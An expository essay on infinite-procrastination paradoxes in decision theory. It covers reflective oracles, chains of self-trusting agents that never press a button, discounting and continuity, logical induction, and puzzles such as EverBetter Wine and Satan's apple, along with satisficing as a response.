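The rules don't contradict each other because the oracle may give either answer when a probability exactly equals the threshold. Consider a program that asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would then always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and at exactly 0.5 the rules allow either answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle obeys the rules for all such programs at once.

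An agent can use the oracle to choose whichever of two actions has the higher expected utility, and if the two are equally good, the agent follows the oracle's answer. When finitely many of these agents interact, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Every Nash equilibrium of the game also arises from some oracle.

### Certain of a press that never comes

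An infinite sequence of these agents faces the button. Program A(i) outputs 1 if agent i presses, and program B(i) outputs 1 if agent i or a later agent presses. Pressing is worth 1 to agent i, and waiting is worth the probability that B(i + 1) outputs 1. So agent i must press if that probability is below 1, and may do either if it is 1.

B(i) should output the value of "A(i) or B(i + 1)", but it can't run B(i + 1), because that would require running B(i + 2), and so on without end. Instead it uses the oracle to output 1 with the probability that "A(i) or B(i + 1)" is true. It queries the oracle on whether this probability is above ½, then tosses a coin. On heads, it outputs 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. On tails, it repeats the procedure with a threshold of ¾ after a yes or ¼ after a no, halving the range each time. This takes two tosses on average.

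The probabilities then have to satisfy the following argument:

1. Suppose B(i) has a probability below 1 for some i.
2. B(i + 1) is no more probable than B(i), so its probability is also below 1.
3. Agent i must therefore press.
4. But then B(i) has probability 1, which contradicts line 1.
5. So every B(i) has probability 1.

Every agent is certain that a later one will press, so every agent may wait. If they all wait, each A(i) is 0, which the rule permits. Each B(i) is "0 or 1", which evaluates to 1, as line 5 requires. When B(1) queries the oracle about later presses, the oracle answers yes, so B(1) outputs 1, which makes the oracle's answer correct. The assignment is consistent, although no agent ever presses.

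Every agent pressing the button would be equally consistent, as would only agent 7 pressing it. The agents therefore don't have to procrastinate, but nothing in their reasoning prevents it. If they all procrastinate, they are not in a Nash equilibrium, since any one of them could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by pressing. The theorem about Nash equilibria assumes finitely many agents, in which case the last one would press, as with a deadline.

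It doesn't help to define B(i) as a search through the later agents that stops at the first press. If nobody presses, the search never halts. The oracle's rules don't cover programs that never halt, so the oracle may still answer yes, and the agents may wait.

No one could build such an oracle in full. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its answers until they settle on the right ones, though nothing signals that they have settled. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) points out that the assumption that all players use the same oracle is hard to justify, though it is less strange for later versions of one agent. In his 2024 post *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski objects that the oracle allows "a sort of 'prophecy'" about what any computation will output, and trusting someone is easy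 if you can foresee everything they do. That makes the button result worse, because the button goes unpressed even with this much foresight.

### An equation with more than one solution

The fault lies in the equation that defines B:

B(i) = A(i) or B(i + 1), for every i

If no agent presses, the equation reduces to B(i) = B(i + 1), which holds if every B is 0 and also if every B is 1. The equation therefore doesn't uniquely define "agent i or a later agent presses", although that statement satisfies it. "Eventually" means the *smallest* solution, in which B(i) is 1 only if agent i or a later agent actually presses.

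Starting with 0 everywhere and applying the equation repeatedly gives the smallest solution. The table shows B(1) to B(5) when only agent 3 presses.

| Round | Starting from 0 | Starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

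If the initial values are 0, the effect of the press at step 3 spreads back to the earlier agents, and agents 4 and 5 correctly stay at 0. Agents 4 and 5 go on believing in a later press if the initial values are 1, even though there isn't one.

For safety goals, the largest solution is the right one. Let C(i) mean that the plant is intact at step i and every later step, so C(i) = "intact at step i, and C(i + 1)". If the plant never explodes, starting every C(i) at 1 gives the correct answer, while starting them at 0 leaves them all at 0. This also shows why trust can pass down an endless chain for "never" goals but not for "eventually" goals.

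The oracle's rules don't pick out the smallest solution. If the agents had to use that solution, procrastination would be impossible, because an agent could wait only if a later press really was certain. There could then be no last press, since the agent after it would have to press too.

### Probabilistic logic

Reflective oracles grew out of a logic that Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász developed in 2013, which assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those same probabilities. Alfred Tarski had shown in the 1930s that a theory like Peano arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences, and MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents the logic as a loophole in that result. Its main principle, as *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives it, is this:

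If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The system's beliefs about its own probabilities are accurate to any desired precision, but not exact. For example, it assigns a probability of 30% to the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." It is certain that this probability lies between 29.99% and 30.001%, but unsure whether it is below 30%. A fixed-point theorem proves that a suitable probability assignment P exists, but gives no way to compute it.

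This logic also permits endless waiting. To prove this, let G(i) be the statement "some agent after agent i presses the button", and suppose agent i presses exactly when P(G(i)) is below 0.99.

1. Suppose P(G(i)) is below 0.99.
2. G(i + 1) implies G(i), so P(G(i + 1)) is below 0.99 too.
3. By the reflection principle, the system is certain of line 2's conclusion.
4. It is therefore certain that agent i + 1 presses.
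5. So P(G(i)) is 1, which contradicts line 1.

P(G(i)) is therefore at least 0.99 for every i, and every agent waits. The agents have no choice, because the rule determines their action at every probability.

Suppose these probabilities are all strictly above 0.99. Then the system assigns probability 1 to each numbered agent (1, 2, and so on) waiting, yet assigns at least 0.99 to somebody pressing. If the steps were only the ordinary numbers, the probability of a press would be 0, because it would be the sum of the probabilities of a first press at each step, which are all 0. But P spreads its probability over all the models of its theory, including nonstandard ones, so it can assign probability to the same kind of imaginary press that satisfied the Yudkowsky–Herreshoff theories.

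### Value that the agent never collects

Ordinary planning methods have the same weakness, even without any self-reference. Dynamic programming, the standard method for planning over many steps, gives each situation a value, which is the most the agent can get from there. The value of a situation must equal the best the agent can do by taking one action and then getting the value of wherever that leads. With no discounting, the button problem gives

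V = max(1, V).

Every V of 1 or more solves this. If V = 5, the method rates waiting above pressing, although no agent can get more than 1. An agent that knows this limit can rule out every solution except V = 1, which is correct. But then waiting leads to a situation worth 1 and pressing yields 1, so the method rates them equally. An agent can therefore wait at every step and earn 0 without ever making a choice that the method rates as inferior.

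Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage addressed this in *How to Gamble If You Must*, their 1965 book on gambling problems, and Martin Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes gives a version of the result for planning problems. A policy, or rule for what to do in every situation, is optimal if it meets two conditions. Its actions must never reduce the total of what the agent has already collected and the value still available, and the value still available must shrink to zero over time.

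| Policy | Value lost through bad choices | Value never collected | Total earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press at once | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wait 50 times, then press | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Smash the button | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always wait | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that always waits keeps the full value of its situation available but never collects it, which is a numerical example of the difference between safety and liveness. Checking each action against V can detect bad choices, but detecting that the value is never collected requires evaluating the whole policy. An agent that calculated the return from always waiting would find that it earns 0, while pressing earns 1, so it would press.

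### Repairs that only break the tie

With V = 1, the agent is indifferent between pressing and waiting, so the simplest fix is to have it press when indifferent. This works in the original problem but fails if pressing has even a slight disadvantage. Suppose the effort of pressing reduces utility by 0.03, and each agent counts only its own effort. Pressing is then worth 0.97, while waiting seems to be worth 1 because the agent is certain that a later agent will press. Every agent therefore strictly prefers to wait, and their false confidence in a later press is as consistent as before.

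A small preference for early presses has the same limitation. Suppose a press is worth 1 at step 1, 0.995 at step 2, 0.9925 at step 3 and so on, approaching 0.99. Pressing at once is strictly best if effort is ignored. Subtracting the effort reduces the value of pressing at step 1 to 0.97, but the equations still let an agent assign endless waiting a value of up to 0.99.

The chance that a successor fails is more promising, but the details matter. Suppose that each wait carries a 1% chance that the line of agents breaks down for good. Pressing is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.99, so without the effort cost the agent presses at once. The tie is gone, but the risk also has a more important effect. If nobody ever presses, the probability of a later press has to satisfy

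b = 0.99 × b,

and the only solution is b = 0. The risk accumulates over successive waits, so any credit given to a distant press shrinks towards nothing.

| Number of waits before the press | Chance that the line survives to press |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% |
| 10 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 36.6% |
| 459 | 0.99% |

This repair still works when pressing lowers the presser's utility by 0.03. An agent will rely on a press three steps later, since 0.99³ is about 0.9703 and pressing now yields only 0.97, but not on one four steps later, since 0.99⁴ is about 0.961. So unless the agents randomise, one of them presses by step 4 if the line survives that long.

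Now suppose the risk halves each time, from 1% at the first wait to 0.5% at the second and 0.25% at the third. Each wait still carries some risk, which breaks the tie. But the chance that the line survives for ever is about 98%. That exceeds 0.97, so if pressing reduces utility by 0.03, all the agents can again wait for ever while each expects a later press with a probability of at least 98%.

The risk that a successor will fail gives an agent a reason to press now only if the failure would do lasting damage. If a successor sometimes forgets to press, the next one can still do it, and nothing is lost unless delay is penalized. Accidental presses, on the other hand, solve the problem. If each agent has an independent 1% chance of pressing by accident, the chance of a press within 459 steps is above 99%, and the agents are right to expect one. An agent that chooses at random between equally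 good actions does better still, since it presses half the time.

The successful repairs all use a continuous utility function. A utility function is continuous if, for any tolerance, however small, there is a step after which nothing the agents do can change the total by more than that. The utility function in the original button problem isn't continuous, because a press counts in full however late it comes. With a continuous function, enough early actions almost completely determine a policy's value, so the policy can't get credit for a press that never happens. Discounting by 0.99 per step gives the same numbers as the constant risk of breakdown. Discounting also let Fallenstein and Soares turn comparisons of total reward into Π1 sentences.

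| Repair | Can everyone wait for ever? | Can they if pressing costs 0.03? |
|---|---|---|
| Press when indifferent | No | Yes |
| Later presses worth slightly less, but never below 0.99 | No | Yes |
| Risk of breakdown that halves at each wait | No | Yes |
| Constant 1% risk of breakdown | No | No |
| Discounting by 0.99 per step | No | No |

Continuity also has a drawback, because it implies that for some finite number of steps, a civilisation that flourishes for that long and then dies out is almost as good as one that flourishes for ever. Someone who rejects this implication has a reason to reject continuity, and will need a budget or a deadline instead. Someone who expects a constant risk of breakdown gets continuity from that risk, without having to care less about the future.

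### What logical induction establishes about self-trust

Models that use oracles or ideal probability distributions ignore the time real agents need to think. *Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) accounts for this with an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them as it runs. The algorithm treats the probabilities as market prices and fast programs as traders, and it sets the prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Early prices may be badly wrong, but over time the algorithm corrects any pattern of errors that a fast program could exploit.

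A logical inductor trusts its future beliefs. Roughly, if it assumes that its future self will find a sentence very likely, then it finds the sentence very likely now. The theorem establishing this trust is approximate because exact trust would be absurd for some sentences, such as "My future self will assign this sentence a probability below 0.5." If the future probability is exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so the present self gives it a very low probability on that assumption. If the present self assumes only that the future probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it assigns the sentence a probability of roughly 0.5. As in Christiano's logic, giving up some precision avoids the paradox.

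The theorem covers future beliefs, not the future actions on which the button problem depends. Another feature of logical inductors helps with the button, though applying it here is an inference. The probability that a logical inductor assigns to each sentence approaches a limit, which is below 1 if the underlying theory can't prove the sentence. Suppose the theory is sound, and the agent waits on day n only if it gives "I press at some step" a probability of at least 1 − 1/n. If the agent waited for ever, the sentence would be false, so the theory couldn't prove it and the limit would be below 1, say 0.98. Some time after day 50, the required probability would exceed the agent's actual one and the agent would press, which contradicts the assumption that it waits for ever.

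The bar has to rise, because with a fixed bar of 0.95, the agent could keep giving the false sentence a probability of 0.98 and never press the button. Even with a rising bar, nobody can say in advance how long the agent will wait.

*Seeking Collaborators* also mentions that an agent that uses logical induction to choose actions eventually stops preferring any fixed, easily computed sequence of actions to its own choices, but only over a constant number of steps. This result assumes continuous utility, which excludes the original button problem. Extending it to longer periods is hard because small doubts add up, so too little self-trust can also stop an agent from acting. For example, an agent might know that steady swimming would get it to a distant island but stay ashore because it slightly doubts that it would keep going after each stroke.

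### Agents that see no reason to change themselves

In the same post, Demski says he has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem, because results about probabilities can be strong enough with "much less suspicious-looking solutions". The results in *Understanding Trust* concern *tiling*, in which an agent's properties persist because the agent does not want to change them. They use updateless decision theory, in which an agent acts in the way it would have wanted to commit to before making any observations.

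In one version, the agent chooses a whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its utility depends only on how it behaves. They don't discuss the button, but this agent would press it as long as it evaluated each policy correctly, because always waiting is worth 0 and any policy that includes a press is worth 1. The drawback is that one enormous calculation settles everything in advance, leaving no thinking for later selves.

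The other version chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but lets the agent miscoordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it chooses red too, so it can end up with $5 instead of $10.

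To rule out such traps, Demski and colleagues assume that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent rates each action in that policy at least as highly as its own action. This assumption doesn't rule out the button problem, because of the tie (again by inference). An agent that always waits, and is certain at each step that a later self will press, rates pressing and waiting equally. The assumption and the theorem therefore both hold. The agent never presses, but it has no strict preference for modifying itself, because a modification that forced a later press would also be worth 1.

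A further theorem replaces this assumption with several weaker ones and limits each self-modification to a single future choice. One requires the agent to expect that the best choice will achieve the best possible value, even if it doesn't know which choice that will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and consider the assumption rather strong. For the button, it amounts to assuming that the successor will achieve V = 1, without checking whether any agent will actually obtain that value. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption by allowing a gap between the expected and the best value, which disappears on average as the agent learns.

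Learning is unlikely to correct the button agent. Demski and colleagues note that an agent can't learn how good an infinite chain of self-modifications is, because it never observes the final consequences at any finite time. Their formal framework excludes chains that don't converge. The button agent has the same learning problem even if it doesn't modify itself.

A follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops the assumption that self-modifications are a special class of actions whose effects are certain. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), the paper gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. If that chance stayed at 1% per step and a disruption stopped the agent for good, waiting would carry the constant risk of breakdown that makes endless waiting worthless. If the agent thought the chance fell fast enough with each step,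 the risk would only break the tie between acting now and waiting.

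## Problems in which later is always better

In the button problem, the best action is to press, but the agent fails to do so. Some problems have no best action. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a 1983 passage in which the philosopher John Pollock describes one. A fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, so there is a best time to open it. Pollock's EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever. Whenever its owner opens the bottle, the wine would have been better a year later, but if he always waits, he never drinks it.

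In two simple versions of the problem, an agent can press a button once, at any step, and gets nothing if it never presses it. Pressing a *growing button* at step t gives t units of utility. Pressing a *capped button* at step t gives 1 − (1/2)^t units, which gets closer to 1 as t increases but never reaches it.

| Step of the press | Growing button | Capped button |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 |
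| 3 | 3 | 0.875 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.992 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.999999 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, every step beats all the earlier ones, and "never" comes last. These preferences are consistent because they contain no cycles. The agent can be tempted to wait without trusting a successor's proofs, because at step 7 it is right that pressing at step 8 would be better. Pressing and waiting are also no longer tied, so a rule of pressing when indifferent never applies.

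### How improvements lead to the worst outcome

*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes the general problem as an infinite sequence of choices, each apparently sensible, that converges to a "limit choice" worth much less than the limit of their values. For the first six steps, the plan to press the capped button at step 7 matches the plan never to press it, and the plan to press at step 1,000 matches it for the first 999. As the planned step gets later, the plans converge to never pressing and their values approach 1, but never pressing is worth 0.

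This can't happen if the agent's utility function is continuous, so that very late actions hardly matter. If the agent also has only finitely many possible actions at each step, a best plan must exist. The proof builds one, an action at a time:

1. Let M be the lowest number that no plan's value exceeds, and list infinitely many plans whose values approach M.
2. Infinitely many plans on the list share the same first action. Keep those and drop the rest.
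3. Infinitely many of the remaining plans share the same second action. Keep those, and continue in this way for every later step.
4. The shared actions form a plan. However many steps we look at, this plan matches others that far whose values are as close to M as we like.
5. By continuity, its value is M.

For the capped button, the list could be "press at step 1", "press at step 2" and so on. The shared action is to wait at the first step and at every later step, so the construction produces the plan never to press. Only the last line fails, because the value of that plan isn't close to the values of the plans it resembles.

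### Growth against discounting

Discounting can make the utility function continuous, but only if it shrinks future rewards faster than they grow. Suppose an agent multiplies any reward at step t by 0.9^t. The table compares the growing button with a button whose reward doubles at every step.

| Step of the press | Reward t, discounted | Reward 2^t, discounted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.95 | 18.9 |
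| 9 | 3.49 | 198 |
| 10 | 3.49 | 357 |
| 11 | 3.45 | 643 |
| 20 | 2.43 | 127,482 |

For the growing button, steps 9 and 10 are equally good, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. After that, one more unit of reward no longer makes up for the discount. The agent will still agree with this plan at step 10. It can then have 10 immediately or 11 one step later, which it values at 9.9, so it presses.

The doubling reward has no best step for pressing the button, because with a discount factor of 0.9 each wait multiplies the discounted value by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. A discount factor of 0.4 would solve the problem, since each wait would reduce the value by a fifth and the agent would press at once. With a factor of exactly 0.5, a press is worth 1 at every step, as in the original button problem. A reward of 1 × 2 × 3 × … × t eventually outgrows any fixed discount factor. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic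 Adversaries* points out that the value equation behind many reinforcement learning methods doesn't converge when expected rewards outgrow the discount.

Even when discounting works, it solves the problem only for agents that care less about later rewards. Knowing what a less patient agent would do doesn't help an agent that doesn't discount the future. With the capped button, agents with different discount factors can disagree only slightly about when to press. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 presses at step 3, and one with a factor of 0.999 presses at step 9, when the button is worth 0.998.

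Another possible solution is to plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, but whether this works depends on whether the horizon moves. If the agent ignores everything after step 10, it presses the button with the growing reward at step 10. If it always looks ten steps ahead, it plans at step 1 to press at step 11, at step 2 to press at step 12, and so on, and never presses. It can avoid this by evaluating the policy it actually follows, which earns nothing within the next ten steps. But it still has to choose a horizon, and one of eleven steps would always have earned more than one of ten.

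### Waits that cost something

If each wait subtracts a fixed amount from the payoff, the capped button does have a best step, because the gain from waiting eventually falls below that amount, however small it is. Suppose the amount is 0.01. Waiting from step 5 to step 6 adds about 0.016 to the button's value, but waiting from step 6 to step 7 adds only about 0.008, so the agent should press at step 6.

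The growing button gains one unit with every wait, so a penalty of 0.01 doesn't give the agent a reason to stop. It only makes never pressing worse. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes an extreme case, in which a man called Donald will stay in Purgatory forever unless he accepts an offer from God. If he spends a day in Hell, he gets two days in Heaven before he returns to Purgatory. A day in Heaven is as good as a day in Hell is bad, so he accepts. At the end of the day, God offers him another day in Hell in exchange for two more days in Heaven, added to the two he has already earned. Donald accepts every such offer, so he spends eternity in Hell.

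If Donald had stopped after n days, he would have had n bad days and 2n good ones, so stopping later would always have been better. Because he never stops, the time in Heaven that God owes him grows without limit and he never gets any of it. Arntzenius and colleagues say Donald's mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. An extra day in Hell is a good deal if he will stop soon afterwards, but a bad one if he will go on accepting forever. They add that the story omits things he would need to know, such as whether God will make more offers after he declines one.

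### Waits that risk everything

Even a risk of losing everything may not give an agent a reason to stop. Suppose an agent starts with 1 unit and can take its winnings or toss a fair coin. Heads triples the winnings, while tails wipes them out and ends the game. Each toss multiplies the expected winnings by 1.5, so an agent that wants the highest expected utility has a reason to toss again however much it has won. After ten tosses, its expected winnings are about 58, but it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of having 59,049 and otherwise has nothing. Delay is normally ruinous only if it goes on forever, but an agent that always tosses again is certain to lose everything, usually within a few tosses.

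*Achilles Heels* has a version in which the player starts with $2 and loses an extra $k if the first tails comes on toss k. If the winnings more than double with each head, a careless calculation gives the strategy of never quitting an infinite expected value. The mistake is to count the winnings at each stage as if the player took them. A player who never quits takes none of them and pays the penalty, so the true expected value is

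−(1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …) = −2 dollars.

Arntzenius and colleagues refer readers to a 1995 article by Landesman on when to end a charitable trust for a realistic version of such puzzles. Suppose a trust holds $1 million, earns 5% a year after inflation, and could do the same amount of good per dollar at any date. After 100 years it would hold about $131 million and could help 131 times as many people. Trustees who want to do as much good as possible always have a reason to wait another year, so the trust never helps anybody.

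The argument for waiting still applies if the trust keeps its capital and spends only its $50,000 of annual interest, since each payment would grow to $52,500 if saved for a year. A better reply to the argument is that no real trust has such favourable prospects forever. Fraud, war or a change in the law might destroy it, and money may do less good in a richer world.

These facts must outweigh the growth. If the trust has a 1% chance of collapse each year, the expected amount still grows by almost 4% a year, even though the trust's chance of surviving for 500 years is less than 1%. The constant 1% risk that was enough to make the button agents press is therefore too small here. The trustees have a best date only if the expected good the money can do eventually stops growing.

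### Leaving the date to chance

An agent can get an infinite expected reward from the growing button and still be sure to press it. At steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it tosses a fair coin, and it presses the first time the coin lands heads. The chance of tails every time is zero, so it will press at some step. Its expected reward is

2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 8 × 1/8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which has no limit.

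The random rule has an infinite expected reward, but it usually earns little. Half the time the agent gets only 2, and it gets more than 64 only once in 64 tries, so pressing at step 100 does better more than 98% of the time. A better random rule is to toss the coin in the same way but wait one more step after it lands heads, which earns 1 more whatever the coin does. Both rules have infinite expected rewards, so comparing those doesn't show that the second rule is better.

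It is also hard to see why the agent would obey the coin. Suppose the first toss lands heads, so the agent should press and collect 2. Starting the procedure again has infinite expected reward, so the agent has a reason to ignore the result. The same is true whenever the coin lands heads. *Achilles Heels* describes a similar trap, in which a player gives up the winnings from one game of infinite expected value and pays a fee to play another. An agent that always prefers another game pays repeatedly and never keeps any winnings.

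For the capped button, choosing the step at random doesn't help. The expected reward is an average of numbers below 1, so it is also below 1, and the agent could get more by picking a late enough step.

### Choosing a whole plan

Perhaps the agent goes wrong by deciding one step at a time. In *Against Optimality*, Pollock argues that rational agents choose plans, and that an action is rational because it belongs to a rationally chosen plan. He imagines an agent that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a one-ton truck. The best single action may be to carry both loads in one trip, despite the risk to the truck's springs. But if there is time for two trips, it is better to carry them separately, and the agent misses this plan because it compares only single actions.

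This explains why "wait one more step" is the wrong thing to evaluate, but it doesn't identify a best plan. Every plan to press the growing button at some step is worse than the plan to press it one step later. Pollock thinks agents rarely have a best plan even in ordinary life. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to one of two offices. Delivering it to the nearer office seems better than delivering it to the farther one, but worse than delivering it to the farther one and then recharging the battery. Delivering it to the nearer office and then recharging is better still, and adding other useful errands can keep reversing the comparison. Pollock therefore recommends that agents work with good plans and improve them when they find something better.

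That is sensible for the robot, which needs time to find each improvement, but it leads to the original problem when the owner applies it to his own wine. He plans to open the bottle in ten years, notices that eleven would be better, revises the plan, and can keep revising it forever. Choosing a whole plan helps only if the agent eventually stops revising it.

Arntzenius and colleagues examine this condition in a puzzle called Satan's apple. In Meacham's (2010) version, from *Binding and Its Consequences*, Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth and so on, speeding up so that all the offers are over in two minutes. The utility of each piece equals its size. If Eve takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, and she loses 10 units. Taking any one piece makes her better off by the size of that piece, whatever she does about the others, because one piece can't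 change whether she takes infinitely many. But if she takes them all, she gains 1 unit from the apple and loses 10, for a total of −9.

Suppose first that Eve makes a single decision about all the pieces. Satan argues that she should include piece 1, because taking it is better than refusing it whatever else she takes. This would be a good argument if she had finitely many options. For example, if one pair of trousers goes better than any other with everything in your wardrobe, your best outfit must include it, because switching to that pair would improve any other outfit. But the argument assumes that there is a best option, and Eve has none, because she can add another piece to any finite set. So even though each piece is worth taking, she can reasonably choose a set that leaves some out.

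Now suppose she decides about one piece at a time. If she can bind herself in advance, she can commit to taking the first million pieces and no more, which gives her almost all of the apple and keeps her in Eden. If she can't, she will have a reason to take the next piece when the million are gone. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she is sure her present choice doesn't affect her later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece, even though she ends up expelled. They compare her to an infinite line of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on her behalf. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37, and the same reasoning applies to every other adviser.

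On this view, Eve reasons correctly but does badly because she can't bind herself. Meacham thinks this defence of the theory is too weak, since it shows only that Eve would have done well in a different situation, one in which she could bind herself. The defence would be fair if no way of making decisions could have saved her in her actual situation. But an agent that follows a rule of taking the first 100 pieces and refusing the rest stays in Eden. So a theory on which Eve should take every piece needs at least some further defence.

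Meacham is right about this, but his objection doesn't give Eve a reason to refuse piece 101 when Satan offers it. She also needs an unusually reliable way to bind herself to her plan. In a footnote, Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with the point that even tiny independent chances of a lapse would defeat the plan. If Eve has a one in ten million chance of taking each later piece against her plan, she is certain to take infinitely many. Accidental presses saved the agents in the original button problem because one press was enough.

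The growing button is even more awkward for an agent that can't bind itself but correctly predicts what its later selves will do:

1. At any step k, a later self that chooses well will get at least k + 1, since it can press at the next step.
2. This is more than pressing now would give, so the agent waits.
3. This is true at every step, so nobody presses.
4. But then the later selves get 0, and the agent at step k should have pressed.

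Therefore, in no combination of choices does every self choose well and correctly predict the others. In the original button problem, by contrast, the agents could consistently all press or all wait. If the agent at step 7 can't control its later selves but thinks they will fail to press, it should press now and take its 7 units.

Arntzenius and colleagues also discuss a case closer to the original problem. Fred has to say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions, and he wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is always indifferent, and he says "0" every time. They say he was irrational if he could have formed an intention at the start to keep saying "1" and didn't, but that none of his choices was irrational if he couldn't have formed one. This wouldn't excuse the original button agent, which needs no plan or intention about the future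 because a single press achieves its goal.

### Is unbounded utility the mistake?

Another response is that nobody should value anything without limit, as the growing button requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to expected utility theory. If there were a limit to how good an outcome could be, an agent would eventually have little left to gain by waiting.

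*Trust in Bayes* discusses an argument for such a limit by Vann McGee, who claims that an agent with unbounded utility will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. In the version that Arntzenius and colleagues use, somebody tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. These are the first three bets:

| Bet | First tails on toss 1 | First tails on toss 2 | First tails on toss 3 | Expected gain |
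|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$3 | 0 | 0 | $1.50 |
| 2 | −$4 | +$9 | 0 | $0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | −$10 | +$21 | $0.125 |

The series continues forever, with larger and larger stakes. Every bet has a positive expected gain, but somebody who accepts them all loses exactly $1 whenever the first tails comes. If it comes on toss 1, for example, he wins $3 on the first bet and loses $4 on the second. (The first bet also takes $1 from him if tails never comes.)

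Arntzenius and colleagues reply that this is Eve's mistake again. Each bet is favourable on its own, but it doesn't follow that the whole infinite set is favourable, so an agent with unbounded utility can refuse the set without being inconsistent. They also think unbounded preferences can make perfect sense. Suppose Methuselah would give up $1 for any chance, however small, of a longer life, provided the extra life would be long enough. This preference seems coherent, and it requires unbounded utility. They call a ban on such preferences a "craven line of retreat", to be used only as a last resort.

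Limiting utility doesn't solve the problem. Pressing the capped button is never worth more than 1, but there is no best step at which to press it. Eve's total in Meacham's version always lies between −10 and 1, and her reasoning can still get her expelled from Eden. One could also limit the growing button's utility by making a press at step t worth t/(t + 1) instead of t. The values would then be 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, so pressing later would still be better.

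A limit on utility makes the choice of date matter less. An agent that presses the capped button at step 7 gives up less than 0.01 compared with any other choice, while an agent that presses the growing button at step 1,000 could have had a million by waiting longer. But only continuity guarantees a best plan, and a bounded utility function can be discontinuous, as the capped button's is.

### When good enough is good enough

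If there is no best date, perhaps the agent can't choose rationally at all, a view Roy Sorensen defended in 2006. An agent that presses the capped button at step 7 knows that step 8 would have been better, and nothing stopped it from waiting. If it is irrational to knowingly take less than one could have, then every available choice is irrational, which philosophers call a rational dilemma.

This verdict counts pressing at step 7, pressing at step 1 and never pressing as irrational without distinguishing better from worse, which doesn't help an agent who still has to choose. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest ranking the choices instead. If God lets you choose any finite lifespan and longer is always better, asking for two years is more rational than asking for one, and asking for three is better still. We can make these comparisons without identifying any lifespan as "the rational choice".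 Sorensen could answer that the ranking only measures how irrational each choice is, but it at least gives the agent a reason to avoid the worst one.

Meacham goes further and specifies which choices are acceptable. When there is no best option, he permits any option whose expected utility is within a tiny margin of the limit. If there is no limit, he permits any option whose expected utility is above a very high threshold. With a margin of 0.01, the agent may press the capped button at step 7 or later. With a threshold of a million, it may press the growing button at step 1,000,000 or later.

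This is a form of satisficing, or choosing something good enough. The economist Herbert Simon developed the idea in the 1950s for people who can't examine every option. Somebody selling a house may accept the first offer above a certain price, because waiting for other offers takes time and the buyer may go elsewhere. With the two buttons, satisficing is justified because always taking the better option leads to the worst result. The usual justification doesn't apply, since the agent knows every option and can have a better one without giving anything up.

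*Can God Satisfice?* (Kraay, 2013) discusses the same appeal to "good enough" in theology. One argument for atheism starts from the premise that for every world God could create, there is a better one. Some critics concede that God can't create the best world, but say that God need only create a good enough one. A God with unlimited knowledge and power doesn't need to save time or effort by ending a search early, so this defence, too, has to rest on the lack of a best option.

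The choice of threshold is partly arbitrary. For the capped button this hardly matters, because margins of 0.01 and 0.001 give almost equally good results. For the growing button, nothing about the problem favours a million over a billion. Arntzenius and colleagues accept this, saying that when utility grows in proportion to lifespan, not even "pick a large number" is useful advice unless one first decides what counts as large. But an agent that picks a threshold arbitrarily can still do far better than one that refuses to pick, just as a hungry donkey between two equally good bales of hay does better to eat either one than neither.

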